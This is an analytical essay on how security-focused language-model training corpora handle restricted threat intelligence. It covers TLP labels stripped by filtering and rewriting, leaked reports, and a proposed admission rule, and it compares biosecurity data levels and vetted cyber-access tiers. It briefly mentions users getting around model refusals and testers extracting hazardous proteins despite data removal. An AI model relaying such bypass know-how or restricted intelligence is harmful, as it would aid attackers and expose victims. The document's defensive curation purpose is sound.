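| Primus | FineWeb; security websites, books and Wikipedia; intelligence collected by staff | Relevance, text quality, near-copies | A review before releasing the text |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Cisco's own crawl | Relevance, language, personal data, repeated paragraphs | None described |
| RedSage | FineWeb; public guides, hacking tutorials, tool manuals | Relevance, near-copies | Asserted but not explained |
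| MiST | Vulnerability records, standards, detection rules, security blogs | Relevance, English, quality of the rewritten text | Promised before any release of the text |

None of the teams describes checking documents for handling labels. Staff may have left out restricted items by hand, particularly at Trend Micro, where specialists chose part of the material, but an outsider can't tell.

All four teams started with a general model and trained it further on a specialised corpus. Even if a team left a document out of that corpus, the general model may already have been trained on a copy from the web.

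### Where the text comes from

Trend Micro's hand-picked set, Primus-Seed, has about 191 million tokens. The company's threat experts collected part of it from public databases, government advisories, intelligence-sharing platforms, underground forums and honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks).

Yu and colleagues count the sharing platforms as open sources, alongside ATT&CK and CISA's advisories, so they may mean platforms that anyone can join. But one platform can hold entries with different labels. Trend Micro's staff could properly read a GREEN entry, but the company released its models to the public, and those models might reproduce the entry for anyone.

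The experts' material may have come from a STIX database. Its seven categories (campaigns, intrusion sets, malware, reports, threat actors, tools and vulnerabilities) are all STIX object types, and the items called reports average just 83 tokens, which looks more like a database entry than a full report. A STIX object holds its TLP label and its description in separate fields. If Trend Micro exported only the descriptions, the export left out any labels, though someone may have used them first to decide what to export. Yu and colleagues don't confirm any of this.

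The quantity at risk is small. Vulnerability records, most of them probably public, make up 98 million of the roughly 100 million tokens that the experts collected. The other 2.4 million tokens are 1.3% of Primus-Seed.

Posts on underground forums seldom have a TLP label, but they can contain stolen data and identify victims without their consent. Investigators also hide their access to closed forums, and a model that repeated a members-only post could reveal that access.

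Cisco built its own crawler because FineWeb's English filter would have discarded useful security text, such as many entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. The crawler started from a list of security websites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance filter. Cisco also wrote special programs for good sources that were "less accessible to URL-based scrapers". Kassianik and colleagues don't name these sources, explain what made them hard to reach, or say whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt. The sources may have been public pages built with scripts, which a simple crawler can fail to read, or pages behind a login meant to keep strangers out.

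Cisco converted files in many formats, presumably including the PDFs in which labelled reports often circulate. The parts of Primus and RedSage that come from FineWeb will contain few PDFs. If any of these four corpora contains copies of labelled reports, Cisco's is a likely one, but the company hasn't published the text.

MiST's blog posts came through RSS feeds, which websites use to announce new posts to other software. A company that puts a post in its feed wants people to read it, so a feed is much less likely than a general crawl to contain a leaked report.

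RedSage excludes private resources such as books from its hand-picked set so that everything in it is openly accessible. This rule is useful, but it tests only whether anyone can open the page, so a copy of Tarnbrook's AMBER report on a document-sharing site would pass.

### What the filters do to a leaked report

A relevance filter makes leaked reports a larger share of the corpus because it discards nearly everything else. The RedSage team ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents and selected about 125 million as related to security. The team then mixed in general educational text, removed near-copies and used only the most recent quarter of the result, about 13 million documents.

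Suppose FineWeb contained 1,000 leaked reports, or one in 24.5 million documents. In a test on other web articles, the classifier identified about 90% of those on security. If it did as well on the leaked reports, it would keep 900 of the 1,000, or about one in 139,000 of the 125 million candidates. A candidate would then be about 176 times as likely to be a leaked report as a document in FineWeb.

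Trend Micro trained its classifier to recognise text that resembles Primus-Seed. The classifier scored every FineWeb document from 0 to 1, and the company kept those above 0.003 because most of the text it sampled below that score was unrelated to security. Removing near-copies then reduced the remaining 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion. Since Primus-Seed included the experts' own threat intelligence, a leaked threat report would probably score high.

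Quality filters might remove some leaked reports by accident, but security developers have reasons to relax them. Cisco tested several simple filters on 1,000 documents that a language model had already judged for quality and relevance. Some filters rejected good pages from CVE and ATT&CK, so Cisco dropped most of the filters. Without them, a terse AMBER bulletin full of abbreviations would also be more likely to stay in the corpus.

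Cisco removed repeated paragraphs rather than repeated documents. If a program like Cisco's processed the investigators' public blog post about Tarnbrook first, it would delete the matching paragraphs from the AMBER report and keep the rest. The corpus would contain the full post but, from the report, only the passages Tarnbrook had never agreed to publish, including the request that opens the gateway.

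### When developers check permission

Trend Micro appears to have reviewed its rights to the *Primus-Seed* text when it came to publish it, after training on it. In April 2025, the dataset page offered only the material from company websites, Wikipedia and MITRE. The other categories made up 59% of the tokens and included everything the experts had collected. The company was still reviewing them for compliance and for "fair use", an exception in American copyright law. It had already used the whole set to train its models, which it offered under the permissive MIT licence.

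The review may well have been careful, but it came too late to be a good safeguard for restricted intelligence. If the reviewers had found an AMBER entry, they could have kept it out of the public dataset, but the models would already have been trained on it.

Suryanto and colleagues write that they checked that RedSage's data were "non-sensitive and appropriately licensed". When they describe how they collected and filtered the text, they don't explain how they checked licences. They also acknowledge that some of the material may be under copyright, say that they used it only for non-commercial research, and promise not to redistribute it without permission. This acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with their claim about licensing, unless "appropriately licensed" includes copyrighted text that the team believed it could use for research.

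Ovadia and colleagues, the MiST team, point out that a public document may still come with limits on redistribution, and that security sources can contain sensitive operational details. Before releasing any training data, they plan to record each source's origin, collection date, licence and "known restrictions". A TLP label would fit in such a record. However, this is a plan for releasing data, and the team made it after training the models.

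The licence on a finished dataset doesn't show that the original publishers agreed to the use of their documents. Trend Micro's *Primus-FineWeb*, the part of the corpus filtered from the web, and *RedSage-CFW*, the web text from Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, both use the Open Data Commons licence ODC-By. This licence covers rights in the database as a collection, not the rights in each document.

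Some datasets also reuse documents from others. RedSage took 80,336 documents from the published part of Primus-Seed, so deleting a page from Primus-Seed now would not remove it from RedSage.

A label check would be technically easy to add. To keep test answers out of the training data, the MiST team compared every training sample with about 467,000 thirteen-word sequences from the test material. This and related checks removed about 3.8% of the candidate samples. Searching the original documents for "TLP:AMBER" would take far less work.

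### How a label disappears while the text stays

Such a search has to come early, because later processing can remove the label. Suppose a longer report begins with these three invented lines:

```
TLP:AMBER
Attackers open the gateway by sending an overlong session name.
They then copy passwords from the server's memory.
```

| Processing step | What happens to the three lines |
|---|---|
| Removing headers and footers | The label goes, and both sentences stay |
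| Dropping lines without end punctuation | The label goes, because it has no full stop, and both sentences stay |
| Removing repeated paragraphs | The label may go if the same notice appeared in an earlier document |
| Rewriting by a model | "An overlong session name can give an attacker access to the gateway. The attacker can then steal passwords from memory." |

None of the four teams describes a separate step for removing headers and footers. But Primus and RedSage both draw on FineWeb, whose text extraction can remove a TLP label along with a page's navigation menus.

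The punctuation rule comes from C4, an older cleaned web corpus that many developers have copied. The rule is meant to remove buttons and menu items, and it also removes labels because they too usually lack end punctuation. Trend Micro applied most of C4's rules to Primus-Seed, but not this one or the one against curly brackets. Yu and colleagues don't give a reason, but the two rules would have removed many commands and much code. Skipping the punctuation rule also kept any labels that earlier steps hadn't removed.

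Some organisations print a long notice under a label to explain who may read the document. The same notice appears on hundreds of reports, so Cisco's program for removing repeated paragraphs could keep one copy and delete the others. A bare "TLP:AMBER" might be too short for the program to compare, depending on settings that Kassianik and colleagues don't give.

Rewriting removes the most evidence. Trend Micro used four language models to turn badly formatted pages into blog posts, textbook passages or questions and answers. It instructed the models to leave titles out of the blog posts and textbook passages. The MiST team built nearly all its mid-training corpus by rewriting. It started with 219,661 items, or about 65 million tokens, and had a model produce paraphrases, lessons, short questions with answers, and explanations of security ratings. This produced about 936 million tokens of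 security text, more than fourteen times the original amount.

The paraphrases are supposed to change the wording but preserve the technical meaning. If one of the original items were an AMBER report, the corpus could repeat its substance several times without its label or any matching sentence, so an auditor who searched for either would find nothing. The team had a model score each rewritten text for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and coherence, but not for whether there was permission to use the source material.

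Rewriting can preserve some record of the source. One of MiST's published samples, a lesson on hiding data in images, ends with a reference to the ATT&CK entry it came from. A developer could also store the source's address and label with every rewritten version. Ovadia and colleagues describe their generated texts as "governed derivatives of their source material", and treating them that way requires such a record.

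### Which withheld details the corpora seek

The developers of these corpora mainly want the kinds of detail that practitioners publish anyway:

| Detail | What the four corpora contain |
|---|---|
| Victims' names | No team seeks them, but they arrive with news stories and reports |
| Sources and access | No team seeks them; posts from closed forums in Primus may reveal some |
| Detection methods | MiST includes published detection rules, but no team describes collecting private hunting queries |
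| Live servers | Some addresses may appear in reports, mostly out of date by the time of training |
| Flaws and exploit code | All four include vulnerability descriptions; RedSage adds examples of attack code, and MiST adds vulnerable code with its repaired version |
| Established techniques | All four seek them, and Cisco gives them extra weight |
| New techniques and attack tools | RedSage includes manuals for many tools and articles on how to use them |

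Filters for personal data offer victims little protection. They search for details such as email addresses, so they would probably leave in a company name like "Tarnbrook Pumps", along with an account of what went wrong there.

Cisco repeated high-quality text on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures in the model's training data, though Kassianik and colleagues don't say how often. They want the model to help defenders, for example by identifying techniques in a threat report.

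About a quarter of the tokens in RedSage's hand-picked set concern offensive skills. These 4,032 documents include hacking tutorials, collections of attack tricks, and write-ups of capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into machines built for practice. A write-up usually gives the exact commands in order, so a beginner can follow it. Attacking the practice machines harms nobody, but some of the methods also work on real ones. All these documents were on the open web, so the sharing tiers would not exclude any of them.

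MiST's filter for blog posts shows the same preference. A language model scored 7,916 posts for how much they dealt with threat intelligence, with the highest scores for posts about attackers, malware, vulnerabilities, techniques and indicators, and 2,995 posts passed. The team wanted to remove general security commentary, which would be of least use to an attacker.

In one test, training on this material didn't make MiST more willing to help with attacks. The original 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to 75.8% of requests for help with attack techniques, and the finished one to 85.3%. The test measures whether a model refuses or deflects such requests, not what it could do for someone who got around its refusals. Ovadia and colleagues caution that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt their questions over a long conversation.

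### How much the doubtful sources add

The published results give little reason to take risks with restricted material. RedSage reports how each part of its training corpus affected scores on nine sets of security questions. The original model averaged 80.8%. Training on the web text alone raised this to 82.7%, on the curated documents alone to 84.5%, and on both to 84.6%. Almost all of the improvement came from the curated documents, which are openly published guides and manuals.

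Trend Micro's results suggest that web text helped more. Its combined test score rose by 2.1% with Primus-Seed alone, 11.5% with the FineWeb text alone and 15.9% with both. But the FineWeb text was more than thirteen times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which source was better per token.

The team compared MiST with a model trained on about 2.4 billion tokens of unrewritten text, made up of MiST's starting items plus Primus. MiST's corpus was less than half that size but gave better results on nearly every test. Careful preparation of public sources may therefore be worth more than a larger collection of uncertain origin.

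These tests are a poor measure of what restricted intelligence would add. Many of their questions come from ATT&CK, CVE and other public references, so a model can answer them using public information. A question about an attack that only an ISAC's members had seen would be a better test, but publishing it would reveal the intelligence. Yu and colleagues also didn't train a version of Primus without the material from sharing platforms and forums, so a curator has no measured benefit to weigh against the risk of including it.

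## Writing an admission rule for threat intelligence

Suppose a curator finds both of Tarnbrook's documents in a crawl: the investigators' CLEAR blog post and a copy of the AMBER report that someone left public on a document-sharing site. None of the four teams that built security corpora describes a rule for this. To write one, the curator has to determine, for every document, whether the originator allowed it to be public and how much a model trained on it could help an attacker.

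### Restricted reports found in public

The obvious argument for admitting the AMBER report is that an attacker can already read it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly argues that high-risk biological data can't be removed from the open web, and that regulation achieves little once the knowledge is widespread. TLP labels never expire, so many labelled files are stale and list servers that attackers abandoned long ago. Some files aren't leaks, because the originator later lowered the label or an agency released the file under a public-records law.

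But a report can be exposed without being widespread. It might be on a document-sharing site for a week and reach a dozen readers before the uploader notices and deletes it. If a crawl collects it that week, every developer who downloads the crawl gets a copy. A model trained on it might then repeat parts of it to people who would never have found the site.

The label is also the curator's best evidence of what Tarnbrook wanted. Training a public model on the report could have much the same effect as sharing it, even though the curator isn't a recipient and has promised nothing. The report may also name a victim, and filters for personal data usually leave company names in place.

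Another argument is that if a chatbot quoted Tarnbrook's report to a stranger, other members of the ISAC would have a reason to put less in their future reports. This prediction is plausible, but no measurement supports it, and most members would never hear about one document among millions.

The low cost of exclusion makes the choice easier. Restricted reports are probably a tiny share of any corpus, and in RedSage's tests almost all the improvement came from openly published guides and manuals. A curator who wrongly rejects a few hundred old bulletins loses very little. A sensible default is therefore to exclude anything whose own label is GREEN, AMBER or RED, with two exceptions:

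- The originator has deliberately published the file on its own website, as CI-ISAC did with its GREEN guidelines.
- The originator has published the same text as CLEAR. The curator can then use that copy and drop the other.

Exempting old reports would gain little, because the addresses and hashes, which become outdated fastest, are also the least useful parts for training. The victim's name and any exploit can stay sensitive for years.

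### Permission to publish and safety to train on

The investigators' blog post passes the first test because Tarnbrook agreed to its publication. That agreement covered what one reader could do with one post, but a model is trained on the post together with everything else in the corpus.

Suppose three pages about the gateway are public. The maker's notice names the faulty component, a customer's forum post describes the input that made it crash, and a researcher's article explains how to exploit the same kind of fault in another product. Each author could reasonably have thought their own page posed little risk. A model trained on all three might be able to reconstruct most of the exact request that Tarnbrook withheld.

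*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can do something like this. In one experiment, the researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified the hidden city. Afterwards the model could often answer questions about the city's name, country and food, and it did consistently better than chance.

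The model did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, instead of training it on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. So testing a model with a few documents at a time may not show what it would learn from the whole collection. But the method was unreliable, and it used thousands of statements about one hidden fact, far more than a corpus would contain about one gateway.

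Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a test in which models had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions the scores were 3.9% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's scores could be too high, because the tester couldn't switch off its written reasoning and had to rely on a workaround.

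These are trivia questions, and working out an exploit is much harder. A model in ordinary use can also write out its reasoning, which makes combining facts easier. The results still show that judging documents one at a time can miss what they reveal together.

Permission and safety can therefore come apart in either direction:

| | Would help an attacker little | Could help an attacker a lot |
|---|---|---|
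| **The originator allows publication** | The warning about the gateway, and the old hashes | Working exploit code on a researcher's public blog |
| **The originator restricts it** | Tarnbrook's name and its decoy account | The exact request |

A curator who checked only permission would admit the exploit code. A curator who checked only hazard would admit Tarnbrook's name.

There are good reasons not to review public text for hazards. Attackers can already read it, defenders need models that understand it, and any filter will remove some useful material by mistake. Reviewing every page that mentions an attack would probably do more harm than good. These reasons are weaker for the small amount of text that gives code or exact requests that work against systems many owners haven't fixed.

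Wrongly excluding text in that class is also easier to correct than wrongly including it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. But a developer who left dual-use text out can train the model on it later at reasonable cost.

A curator can cut one passage from an article and keep the rest. The same researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 1.8 billion parameters by filtering the training data. When they removed individual medical tokens, the model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. For a CLEAR article that explains an attack and then prints the exploit, this suggests cutting the exploit and keeping the explanation. However,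 medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the researchers warn that a filter that looks for obviously related text may miss some influential tokens.

Unlabelled text needs the hazard check too, and permission to share it is less certain. A post on a vendor's own blog or a government advisory is plainly meant for the public, so its source is enough to establish permission. An unlabelled PDF on a document-sharing site could be an ISAC alert that the ISAC's members must treat as AMBER. The curator should leave it out unless they can identify the author and find evidence that the author published it.

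### Finding the labels

A curator who runs a plain search for "TLP:AMBER" to exclude restricted reports will also find pages that explain the protocol, such as FIRST's own standard, which is labelled TLP:CLEAR but names every colour.

Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of selected documents that are restricted, and recall is the share of restricted documents that the search selects. The numbers in the following example are invented.

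A search for "TLP:AMBER" returns 1,000 documents. Reviewers read them all and find that 100 are restricted reports. The other 900 include guides to TLP, news stories and software manuals. The precision of the plain search is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%.

The curator then also requires the label to appear in the header or footer and the document to contain no other TLP colour.

| | Restricted | Not restricted | Total |
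|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fails at least one | 28 | 892 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision rises to 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. Recall among these hits falls from 100% to 72%. The eight false alarms are blank templates and training exercises with AMBER headers. The 28 missed reports are more worrying:

- Twelve label their sections separately, so they contain GREEN as well as AMBER.
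- Nine end with a legend that explains all the colours.
- Seven have the label only on the cover or in the first line. Some of these are old, and version 1.0 of FIRST's standard only recommended a label on every page, where version 2.0 requires it.

True recall is even lower because the search missed reports that spell the label differently or show it only as an image. If there are 50 such reports, the corpus contains 150 restricted reports, and the two conditions catch 72 of them, or 48%.

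The 90% precision may not hold for another corpus either. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 hits were restricted. If the conditions worked as well as before on each kind of document, they would select about seven restricted reports and nine harmless pages, and precision would fall to 45%.

For an admission rule, recall matters more than precision. Deleting all 1,000 hits would remove every restricted report among them, along with 900 harmless pages, which are 0.007% of a corpus of 13 million documents. The main loss would be the guides to TLP, which a model for security work ought to learn from, but the curator can keep those by exempting the websites of FIRST and the national agencies.

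A curator who wants to keep more documents can add a second stage of review. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, using a list of terms to pick out suspicious documents and a trained classifier to review each one. Here, the label search would pick out the documents, and a classifier or a person would decide whether the label applied to the document itself. At two minutes each, a person could read all 1,000 in about 33 hours. The strict conditions are better for deciding which documents to read first than for deciding which to delete.

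### What to borrow from the sharing tiers

TLP relies on people being able to change their minds about sharing. If Tarnbrook learns that its report has spread too widely, it can ask recipients to delete the report and stop using it, but it is hard to remove that information from a trained model.

Methods for making a trained model forget are still weak. *Shaping capabilities* compared one of the best with filtering by measuring how much further training on medical text the largest models needed to recover the lost ability. Filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as much text as models that had undergone the forgetting method, depending on the kind of filter. So **originator control** has to come before training. A developer could publish a deadline for originators to object and record which version of the corpus contains each document. Later objections would apply to the next model.

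**Graded audiences** are harder to copy. An AMBER report and a CLEAR post can have different readers in the same filing system, but a model trained on both has a single set of weights. It is safest to assume that anyone who can use the model might extract something from the AMBER report, so the model's audience should be no wider than the narrowest audience of anything in its training data. An ISAC that wanted to train a model on its members' reports would need a separate model, available only to members.

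Under TLP, one email from the originator is enough to permit a wider audience. Permission for training has to cover more, because "you may train on this" could mean a private detection tool or a model that anyone can download. The request should state who will train the model, who will have access to it, whether the developer will release its weights, and whether other models will rewrite the text first. Tarnbrook might well agree to the detection tool but refuse any other use.

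**Release after a delay** suits training best, because a document that misses this year's corpus can go into next year's. A fixed delay like MS-ISAC's two weeks works for server addresses but not for the exact request, which stays dangerous until most owners have repaired their gateways. A curator could instead tie release to an event, such as internet scans showing that few unrepaired gateways remain. The standard should be stricter than for a web page, because people may use the model for years and nobody can withdraw downloaded weights.

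### Grading data by what a model could learn

With those changes, a curator could respect the tiers' limits on who may receive a report, but the tiers would still not grade text by how hazardous it is. In biology, researchers have proposed a scheme that does.

More than 100 researchers have called for controls on data that could help AI systems cause harm, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, recount. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Each level depends on what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from the data:

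| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a confirmed identity |
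| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments for the top two levels. A researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave it. If someone trains a model there on the most hazardous data, the weights stay on that computer. Health researchers in England already use this approach for patient records, but not for training large models.

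For Tarnbrook, a scale like this would put the exact request near the top and the two RED items, the company's name and its decoy account, at the bottom. It would be a better guide to hazard than TLP, but it can't replace the label because it would leave the name unprotected.

Experiments give the levels some support. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks about human viruses after its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Its predictions improved when researchers later trained it further on human viruses. The data evidently matter, but anyone with the data and a downloadable model can undo the exclusion.

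Leaving data out doesn't always work even without such training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got ESM3, a protein model, to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed sequences of concern. The review still recommends checking where data came from and excluding the most sensitive data, alongside other safeguards.

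Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels a set of hypotheses. They assume that data on how a virus behaves are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If such predictions work generally, the levels will need revision.

Another difficulty is speed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. Security has the same problem. A review that took weeks would have delayed Microsoft's hunting queries for the SharePoint attacks.

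The plan for running the scheme has features that TLP lacks. An independent board would write objective rules. Researchers would classify data before collecting it, and they would be guaranteed a decision by a set date and a right to appeal. The rules would cover only new data.

That limit is serious for threat intelligence. Virus data of this kind come from laboratories with expensive equipment and trained staff, so there are relatively few places to control, whereas anyone with a copy of the gateway's software can look for the flaw, and decades of exploits are already public. A curator could borrow the test of what a model would learn from the text, but could not expect a board to control the supply.

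### Grading users instead of data

AI developers already vary access to hazardous security skills by user, but they do it after training. The model has the skills and refuses most people who ask for dangerous help, though less often when the developer has vetted them.

OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Its present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) covered the launch). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The current terms are:

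| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
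| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

The checks resemble those of a sharing centre. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can offer full membership of FIRST as evidence, and Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. An earlier version of the terms, also from October, said that Anthropic considers whether an applicant might pass capabilities on or whether a government might compel access. Microsoft had the same concern about some members of MAPP. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an outside company verifies each business before OpenAI decides whether it is eligible.

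What each tier allows also depends on how capable the model is. Under OpenAI's terms, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. TLP and subscriptions don't adjust in this way when the same information becomes more dangerous.

A developer can also take back access to a model, which it can't do with training data. Anthropic retains most participants' data to watch for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator turns them on. After making an error, OpenAI told some users to verify their identity again and reapply, without promising to restore their access.

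Staged release works here too. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that vetted users would first get broader help from its Opus and Sonnet models and later get access to Mythos-class models. Releasing in stages lets the company stop if one goes badly.

All this depends on the developer running the model on its own servers, because nobody checks who is using downloaded weights. Even on the developer's servers, determined users sometimes get around refusals. Vetting also deals only with hazard. An approved tester is still a stranger to Tarnbrook, so a vetted-access programme gives a developer no reason to admit the AMBER report.

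Grading training data by hazard can work together with vetting users. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing the most hazardous content from training data and having models refuse it to almost everyone. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get the next category, and the rest would be open to all. *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically set up user verification for biology. Security already has user verification but lacks a shared scale for grading training text.

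### A draft rule

The curator can write the rule as a sequence of steps, starting with a permission check so that reviewers don't read restricted reports just to judge how hazardous they are.

1. **Search the original files for handling labels** and other restrictive marks, before any cleaning or rewriting. Exclude a document if its own label is GREEN, AMBER or RED, unless one of the two exceptions applies.
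2. **Check where unlabelled documents came from.** Admit those that the author or publisher evidently put online for everyone. Exclude security documents from upload sites unless someone can confirm that the author published them.
3. **Look for ready-to-use attack details in the remaining text.** Cut working exploits and exact requests for flaws that many owners haven't repaired, and keep the explanation around them. Related pages about the same flaw should go to one reviewer together.
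4. **Match the hazard limit to the release plan.** If the developer will release the weights, the cut passages should stay out. If it will run the model itself and vet users, it can consider adding some of them later to a version for those users.
5. **Keep a record for every document**, with its address, date, label and the reason for the decision, and attach the record to any rewritten copies. Accept objections until a published date.

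Copyright needs its own check, because a CLEAR label doesn't grant a licence.

Under this rule, the investigators' blog post goes into the corpus and the AMBER report stays out, even though they share several paragraphs. If a researcher later finds the gateway flaw independently and publishes the exact request, the article passes the first two steps. At the third step, the curator leaves out the request until most owners have installed the fix, but keeps the rest of the article, including the instructions for checking whether a gateway is vulnerable.
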